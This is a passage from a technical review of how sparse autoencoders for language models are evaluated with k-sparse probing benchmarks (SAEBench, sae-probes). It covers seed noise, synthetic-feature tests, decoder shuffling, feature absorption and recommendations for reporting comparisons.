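Two SAEs with the same design and training data can learn quite different latents if they start from different random weights. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which such runs shared only about 30% of their features. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, even when reconstruction appears to have converged, the decoder directions from different seeds can be hardly more alike than they would be by chance.

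The seed's effect on probing scores depends heavily on the version of the test. For the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that Vafaii and colleagues trained, the standard deviation between seeds on sae-probes at k = 1 was 0.001 to 0.004. On the original SAEBench test, Korznikov and colleagues found a spread of about 0.03, which is more than three times the largest reseed noise in Chanin's table.

More evaluations of the same SAE do nothing about this part of the noise. With $S$ training runs per design and $R$ evaluations of each, the variance of a design's average score is

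$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{S R}$$

If training contributes a standard deviation of 0.03 and evaluation contributes 0.009, the score of one SAE evaluated once has a standard deviation of 0.0313. Averaging five evaluations of that SAE lowers this to 0.0303. Training five SAEs, evaluating each once and averaging their scores lowers it to 0.014.

The same threshold formula works for training runs, with $s$ now the standard deviation between them. For SAEBench at k = 1, lowering the threshold to 0.03 takes about nine training runs per design, and a true gap of exactly 0.03 would still pass only about half the time. For sae-probes, with $s$ at 0.003, five runs per design give a threshold of 0.004. If Gemma Scope SAEs vary between seeds as much as those in Korznikov and colleagues' study, retraining alone could therefore easily produce a lead of 0.034 on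 SAEBench between two SAEs, one of each width.

### Four very different autoencoders

Chanin also tested whether the metrics can distinguish between SAEs during training. He trained four SAEs of width 32k on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, one BatchTopK and one Matryoshka at each L0 target (50 and 100). He trained each SAE on 1.5 billion tokens and evaluated it at 28 checkpoints.

For a given metric, he averages each SAE's score over its checkpoints after the first 100 million tokens and takes the standard deviation of the four averages. He then fits a smooth curve to each SAE's scores over time and measures how far the individual scores deviate from it. The signal-to-noise ratio is the first number divided by the second. At a ratio of 1, the SAEs differ from each other about as much as a single SAE's score fluctuates between checkpoints.

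The ratio for sae-probes is between 5.4 and 6.6 for k from 1 to 16. For SAEBench's original test, it is 4.2 at k = 1 and falls to 2.8 at k = 10. The ratios for both tests are above 2, which Chanin treats as comfortable, but far below the 14.2 for reconstruction error. A ratio of 4.2 means that one checkpoint from each SAE is enough to tell a typical pair of these four SAEs apart, though the closest pair may still be hard to separate.

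Each SAE here was trained only once, so the signal in this ratio includes any luck in training. A design that got a good random start would look better at all 28 checkpoints. This matters more for the original test, because its scores depend heavily on the training seed.

### Four similar autoencoders

Researchers more often compare small variations of one design. To test this, Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs, drawing the sizes of their nested dictionaries at random at every training step. The four variants differ only in how many sizes are drawn, from one to four. He trained each variant from three random seeds on 300 million tokens and scored nine checkpoints per run, which gave 108 scores on each metric.

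He then split the variation in each score into differences between the variants, between training seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run.

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| SAEBench, k = 10 | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| sae-probes, k = 2 | 15% | 34% | 50% |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 25% | 9% | 66% |
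| sae-probes, k = 16 | 17% | 21% | 62% |
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |

The variants' share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand simulations of pure noise, so Chanin counts sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5 as carrying a real signal. However, the simulations treat the nine checkpoints of a run as independent, but neighbouring checkpoints of the same SAE are not.

Comparing the first two columns avoids this assumption. If the variants were all equally good, their averages would still differ, because each average comes from just three training runs. The variance of those averages would be about a third of the variance between seeds. For sae-probes at k = 1, the expected share is therefore less than 3% (a third of 8%), and the observed share is 27%. For SAEBench at k = 1, the expected share is 24% (a third of 71%), and the observed share is 5%. The differences between variants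 on SAEBench are smaller than chance differences between training runs would normally produce.

The sae-probes result passes this check at k = 1 and k = 5, but at k = 2 the observed 15% is barely above the 11% expected by chance. It would be strange for a real difference between dictionaries to show up with one latent and with five but not with two. Three seeds per variant are probably too few to tell whether the difference is real.

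A different variant scored best on SAEBench's one-latent metric for each of the three training seeds, so a researcher who trained each variant once could have reported any of three winners. This is weak evidence about the metric, since choosing among four variants at random gives three different winners 38% of the time. On sae-probes at k = 5, the same variant scored best for all three seeds, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

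The ranking on SAEBench also depended on k. For the first training seed, the rankings at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4. With only four SAEs, unrelated rankings have a correlation of −0.4 or lower in 38% of cases, so it is more likely that both rankings were mostly noise than that the two settings reward opposite things.

The split also indicates where extra compute would help. On sae-probes at k = 1, most of the variation is between checkpoints, so averaging several late checkpoints makes the score steadier. Some of that variation is real improvement during training, which is a reason to compare SAEs at the same number of tokens. On SAEBench at k = 1, most of the variation is between training seeds, which only more training runs can average out.

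### Why sae-probes is steadier

Chanin attributes the lower noise to the larger set of tasks, which surely helps. If the noise on each task is independent, going from 35 tasks to 113 divides the noise in the average by 1.8. The reduction may be larger because SAEBench's tasks come from only five sources and share many texts. Going from 5 independent sources to 27 would divide the noise by 2.3. Neither reduction is enough to explain the drop from 0.009 to 0.001 on the 65k Gemma Scope SAE.

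Chanin also credits the search over penalties, but that can do little when the probe has only one latent. The choice of latents could matter more. The sae-probes evaluations by Vafaii and colleagues rank latents by a normalised mean difference, which makes them less likely to pick a latent with large but erratic activations. If much of SAEBench's noise comes from choosing between latents with nearly equal scores, a better ranking rule would reduce it. The same evaluations also pool differently, using the last token of each text. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Running sae-probes on random subsets of 35 tasks would be an easy way to measure how much the number of tasks contributes.

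### What to report

A comparison of two SAEs needs the following details for a reader to judge it.

1. **The test.** Give the version, k, the type of score and the software release. The sae-probes package can also test probes with scarce data or unequal classes, and PyPI's *sae probes* page recommends the "normal" setting for standard benchmarking.
2. **The SAEs.** Give the width, the number of training tokens and the L0 of each SAE, measured on the same texts. If the claim is about a new design, test it at several L0 values next to a baseline with the same training, as Karvonen and colleagues recommend.
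3. **Evaluation seeds.** Run both SAEs on the same five seeds without reusing saved activations from one seed to the next, and report the average and standard deviation.
4. **Training seeds.** A claim about two particular SAEs doesn't need any retraining. A claim about designs needs at least three training runs of each, and preferably five. Chanin's 300-million-token SAEs took about three hours each on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, so five runs of two designs would take about 30 hours. The standard deviation should be the one between training runs, since counting repeated evaluations or checkpoints as extra runs makes the threshold too low.
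5. **Checkpoints.** Decide before looking at the scores which checkpoints to use, and use the same ones for both SAEs.
6. **The threshold.** Report it alongside the gap, and say how many SAEs or settings were compared. If the gap is below the threshold, give the range of differences that the data still allow instead of calling the SAEs equal.
7. **Other settings.** Report k = 1, 2 and 5, on both versions of the test if possible, with the results for each task. A lead that comes from three tasks out of 113 is a different finding from a small lead on most of them.
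8. **Reference points.** Include the scores of a dense probe and of the best single channel. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia lists these as 0.95 and 0.65 on SAEBench's tasks, so the ceiling no longer has to be borrowed from Pythia-1B.

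## Whether the score tracks the quality of the dictionary

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers have made artificial activations from features they chose, which lets them grade an SAE against known features.

### Activations made from known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, define 16,384 features, each a fixed direction $f_i$ of length 1 in a space of 768 dimensions. To make one activation, their program picks which features are present, gives each of them a strength $c_i$, and adds them up:

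$$x = b + \sum_i c_i f_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector. On average, 34 features are present at a time. There are more than 768 features in total, so their directions can't all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, and a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that Gemma-2-2B would have about this much overlap if it represented a billion features.

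They also made a few features very common and most rare, down to about one activation in 2,000. Two-thirds of all the features belong to trees, in which a child feature can appear only with its parent and never with a sibling, much as a dog can be a poodle or a beagle but not both.

An SAE trains on these activations without seeing the features, and two scores then grade it. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well its decoder directions match the true ones. It pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total, and averages the absolute cosines:

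$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |d_j \cdot f_i|$$

where $L$ is the number of latents. A perfect dictionary has an MCC of 1, and random directions would get roughly 0.15. The other score, F1, measures how accurately the latents fire. It compares each latent with its best-matching feature, counts any activation above zero as firing, and averages over latents.

Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to both MCC and F1. The Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one at a time to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained, reconstructs these activations best but scores badly on both metrics. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but score highest on both. A useful probing score should detect this kind of difference.

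### 35 autoencoders and 92 tasks

To test whether the score tracks the quality of the dictionary, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations, using five designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Each SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than a language model has concepts. He assumes that each SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most common features.

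Each of the 92 probing tasks tests whether an activation contains a particular feature or a Boolean combination of features, such as feature 17 together with feature 1,098. The combinations stand in for human concepts that a model might represent with several features, such as "the letter L", which covers a capital and a lowercase version. For each task, Chanin draws up to 1,024 training activations and 3,000 test activations, half of them positive, and fits a k-sparse probe.

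Some tasks are negative controls, which use only features outside the 4,096 most common. The SAE should have no latents for these features, so a better SAE shouldn't score higher on these tasks.

Unlike real tasks, the synthetic ones have no texts to pool over, no wrong labels and no dataset shortcuts. A good result on them therefore supports the choice of latents and the classifier, but not the rest of the benchmark.

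### How well the rankings agree

Chanin ranks the SAEs by probing accuracy and by each quality score, then computes the Spearman correlation between the probing ranking and each quality ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Task | MCC, k = 1 | MCC, k = 4 | MCC, k = 16 | F1, k = 1 | F1, k = 4 | F1, k = 16 |
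|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
| Boolean combination | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Boolean, partly outside the SAE | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Control, single feature | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.37 |
| Control, Boolean | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.53 |

Probing accuracy tracks direction match (MCC) fairly well and firing accuracy (F1) less well. This seems odd, since the probe uses only the encoder's output and MCC uses only the decoder. Chanin attributes it to latents that fire too often, which lower F1 but have little effect on probing accuracy or MCC.

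The best k depends on the concept. For single features the correlation is highest at k = 4 and drops at 16, while for combinations it keeps rising. Combinations need more latents for the same reason that split concepts do. If a concept covers two equally common features that never occur together, a latent that tracks one of them has an accuracy of only 0.75, even in a flawless dictionary. With two latents, the score can reflect how good the latents are. Nobody knows whether "nurse" or "French" is a single feature or a combination inside a language model, which is another reason to report several values of k.

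Chanin's plots of the same test include all 35 SAEs at k = 16 but only 15 of them at other values of k, and the table may do the same. With 15 SAEs, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.76 is too small to be meaningful.

A bigger problem is that the 35 SAEs differ in L0 as well as design. MCC rises gently with L0 or levels off, and if probing accuracy does too, the two will correlate even if probing can't distinguish good SAEs from bad ones at the same L0. A careful researcher would compare SAEs at the same L0, but Chanin doesn't report a correlation for that comparison.

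The synthetic data may also help explain why ReLU SAEs do so well on SAEBench's one-latent test. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary much more, ReLU SAEs had the best MCC of any design, though they don't know why. If concepts in language models vary as widely in strength, ReLU's high probing scores could partly come from better directions.

### When the negative controls fail

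The controls behave well on the standard data, where their correlations with MCC are weak or negative. Chanin then trained new SAEs on three variants of the data and repeated the single-feature tasks at k = 16. These are the correlations with MCC:

| Synthetic data | Common features | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Features half as frequent | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Features 1.5 times as frequent | 1.00 | 0.73 |
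| Strengths 2.5 times as variable | 0.98 | 0.67 |

(These figures include a few deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one, so the standard values differ slightly from those above.)

On two of the variants, SAEs with better directions also score higher on features they are supposedly too small to hold. According to Chanin, when these features are frequent enough, a probe can detect them through latents for related features. This explanation fits the variant with more frequent features, but doesn't obviously fit the one with more variable strengths. Chanin describes both as having higher firing rates, but making strengths more variable doesn't change how often features occur.

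The evidence is also limited because each variant has one set of tasks and only nine SAEs, of which five were trained normally and two have random weights. If those two came last in both rankings and the orders of the other seven were unrelated, the correlation would still average roughly 0.5. The contrast with the half-frequency variant, which has the same mix of SAEs but a correlation of 0.13, is better evidence of a real change.

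A probe can detect a feature even if the SAE has no latent for it. Suppose a parent feature is present in 5% of activations and its child in 1%, always with the parent. A latent that fires exactly when the parent is present will fire on every positive example of the child and only about 4% of the negatives, so a probe using that latent alone would be 98% accurate on a balanced test set.

Feature hedging makes this even easier, because it mixes missing features into the latents that a narrow SAE has. In the earlier one-latent calculation, the latent would fire at 0.97 on the parent alone and at 1.20 when the child was also present, so a cut-off at 1.1 would detect the child perfectly.

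A latent for medicine in general could be mistaken for a latent for nurses in the same way, so negative texts that share the broader concept, such as biographies of surgeons, make the test stricter.

### High scores from imperfect latents

At k = 16, almost every trained SAE has a probing score above 0.99 on the single-feature tasks, while MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. The probing scores are so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish the better SAEs from the worse ones.

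A rough calculation shows how such poor directions can classify so accurately. The synthetic activations have an average length of 28, so unrelated features add noise of about $28/\sqrt{768} \approx 1$ along any one direction. A feature has a typical strength of 4.5. A latent with a cosine of 0.56 to the feature's direction receives 2.5 of that, and a threshold halfway between 0 and 2.5 classifies about 89% of a balanced test set correctly. For a latent with a cosine of 0.79, the signal is 3.6 and the accuracy is about 96%. The gap between the two SAEs is therefore visible when the probe uses one latent, but combining sixteen latents may close it.

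Scores on real benchmarks are further below the maximum. The 16k Gemma Scope SAE averages 0.87 on SAEBench at k = 5. Individual tasks can still saturate, and a task on which every SAE scores 1.0 does not distinguish between them.

The score also does not penalise a latent for firing too often, because the probe sets its own threshold. Suppose a concept is present on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and a latent fires at 5 on those 100 and at 0.3 on 990 others. A probe with a cut-off at 2 makes no mistakes. But someone who treats every activation as a sign of the concept would be wrong on 990 of the 1,090 tokens where the latent fires, which gives an F1 of 0.17.

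Balanced classes would hide much of this fault even if the probe couldn't move its threshold. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, classifying 10% of the negatives as positive lowers accuracy by only five percentage points. If the concept is rare, though, 10% of the negatives can far outnumber the positives.

This matters most for SAEs with a high L0. On the synthetic data, F1 falls steadily as L0 rises for four of the five designs, and for Matryoshka it peaks at around 25 to 30. SAEs with a low L0 tend to have latents that are usually right when they fire but miss many cases, while those with a high L0 tend to have latents that catch more cases but are wrong more often. The absorption study by Chanin and colleagues found the same trade-off in Gemma Scope. A k-sparse probe can ignore weak extra activations but can't recover missing ones, so the score favours SAEs with a high L0.

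### A shuffled decoder

A sparse probe never uses the decoder. To demonstrate this, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of the 16k Gemma Scope SAE, so that a latent for French might add the direction for football to the reconstruction. At k = 5, the probe's accuracy on three SAEBench datasets went from 0.858 to 0.857. On sae-probes it stayed at 0.881.

Nobody would use such an SAE by accident, since its reconstructions would be terrible. The practical concern is a decoder that is only partly wrong. Changing a model's behaviour by turning latents up or down depends on the decoder, and a probing score gives no direct evidence about it.

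By contrast, shuffling the decoder lowered the main score on RAVEL, another SAEBench metric, from 0.697 to 0.290. RAVEL tests whether swapping latent values can change one fact, such as the country the model associates with Paris, without changing another, such as the language spoken there.

Shuffling the decoder directions among the latents wouldn't change the MCC either, because the MCC compares the set of directions with the set of features, regardless of which latent each direction belongs to. The agreement between probing and MCC on synthetic data therefore can't show that each latent's encoder detects the feature its decoder direction represents. F1, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define it, would drop sharply, because in that definition a latent's decoder direction determines which feature the latent should fire on.

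### Absorption in the first-letter task

Absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one, affects both the encoder and the decoder. The standard test uses spelling, because a token's first letter is known for certain. Chanin and colleagues put single tokens into prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the activation at that token. They trained a dense probe for each letter, then looked for latents that detected the same letter.

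The "starts with S" latent that misses "short" comes from a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3 and has a fairly good F1 of 0.81. The latent for "short" has a cosine of only 0.12 with the dense probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, switching off that latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

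Raising k reveals the split between lowercase and capital L. Going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, F1 was flat from k = 1 onward. Chanin and colleagues count a split when an added latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, and they report that any threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 would detect splits about as well.

A flat curve does not rule out absorption. If fifty words each have a latent that absorbs "starts with S", adding any one of these latents to the probe barely changes F1. Absorption can also reduce accuracy only slightly. A latent that fires on 95% of S-words and nothing else gets 0.975 accuracy on a balanced test, and that score does not show that the missing 5% are particular words on which the latent always fails.

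Absorption can also look like splitting. In the same study's toy setting, the general feature is present in 25% of cases and the specific feature in 5%, always together with the general one. After absorption, the general latent fires on 80% of the cases where the general feature is present, for an F1 of 0.89. Adding the specific latent raises F1 to 1, so the test result would look like a harmless split, even though the specific latent's decoder mixes the two features.

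Partial absorption is even harder to notice. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary, its latent sometimes kept firing weakly when the specific feature was also present, with a value of 0.22 compared with 1.00 when the general feature appeared alone. A probe with a low cut-off would classify both cases correctly.

Measuring absorption takes an extra step after the k-sparse probe finds the main latents. Chanin and colleagues look for tokens that the dense probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents activate. They then check whether one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This check stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

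Karvonen and colleagues replaced the causal check with a calculation that works at every layer. With $p$ as the dense probe's direction, latent $i$ contributes $h_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$, and the score for a token is

$$\frac{\text{contribution of absorbing latents}}{\text{contribution of absorbing latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}$$

If the main latents contribute 1 and the others 3, the score is 0.75. The score is 0 if the main latents account for everything the probe detects in the activation.

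This version catches partial absorption, but its default settings are very loose. Once the main latents fall short, any other latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, however small its overlap with the probe. An SAE with hundreds of active latents could have many small overlaps that have little to do with absorption. If Ghosh and colleagues used the defaults, this might have inflated the 44% absorption rate of the ReLU SAE with the highest probing score in their study. The L1 penalty also weakens the main latents, which leaves a larger shortfall for other latents to fill.

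Newer work still uses the same procedure. *Tree SAE* (2026) keeps the 0.03 threshold and counts a letter as represented only if F1 is above 0.4. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts. It also reports a stricter measure, which requires the main latents to be essentially off and a single other latent to supply at least 40% of the probe's signal.

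The spelling task can also test whether latents that classify well are useful for anything else. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model named by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on another. This worked better with the 16k SAEs than the 65k ones, and best at an L0 of 75 to 150. They say this matches the pattern in F1, but in early layers their F1 scores peak at an L0 of about 25 to 50. Classification performance seems to be only a rough guide to which latents are good for editing.

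### The dense-probe gap on synthetic data

When dense probes beat SAE latents on real text, the model may have no single feature for the labelled concept. Synthetic data rules out this explanation because every label is a true feature with its own direction. On such data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a mean F1 of 0.974 for dense probes and about 0.88 for the best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE. They conclude that the gap is a genuine limitation of current SAEs.

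The two figures measure rather different things. The dense probes were trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features. For each feature, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried 499 thresholds on validation data and kept the one with the best F1. The SAE figure involves no labels or tuning. It is an average over latents rather than a fixed list of features, so two latents can be graded on the same feature while another feature is left out.

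The gap of 0.09 therefore includes the benefit of a tuned threshold, which a k-sparse probe also gets. Chanin's own test shows how much the choice of score matters. Probes on 16 latents get over 0.99 accuracy on balanced classes. The dense probes, at the thresholds that maximise F1, find 96.8% of positives on average, so their balanced accuracy could be at most 0.984. A dense probe with a lower threshold would find more positives, so these figures don't show that the latents are better. A fair comparison would use the same features and class balance for both kinds of probe and tune the threshold for each, but neither study reports one.

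Some of the gap is probably real. Raising L0 helps the latents find more cases but makes them fire wrongly more often, and no L0 brings any design close to a perfect F1. An SAE with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features can also be expected to mix features together. It is unknown whether SAEs trained on language models face this difficulty to the same degree, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how they overlap, and some may not be single directions.

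### Concepts without labels

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests that use labels examine only a fraction of an SAE's latents. With 35 tasks and k = 1, the original SAEBench test scores at most 35 latents, or 0.05% of a 65k dictionary. The 113 tasks of sae-probes raise this to about 0.2%. Replacing all the remaining latents with noise would leave the score unchanged as long as the selection rule picked none of them.

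On the synthetic data, where the features are drawn at random, 92 tasks are enough to give a fair idea of direction match across all 4,096 latents. The labelled concepts in real benchmarks are instead ones that people have names for and that websites or researchers had a reason to record, and they are mostly broad and common. This could favour Matryoshka SAEs, whose training pushes broad concepts into the early latents, even if the rest of the dictionary is no better.

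New datasets can somewhat widen the range of concepts tested. For example, Chanin and colleagues built a probing set for parts of speech in their study of hedging. But new datasets can't cover concepts that a model uses and nobody has thought to label, which are arguably the ones an unsupervised method is most needed for. SAEBench's automated interpretability test can cover them because it examines 1,000 randomly chosen latents. Like the probing score, though, it doesn't test the decoder. Its score was 0.790 both before and after the shuffling in Chanin's experiment.
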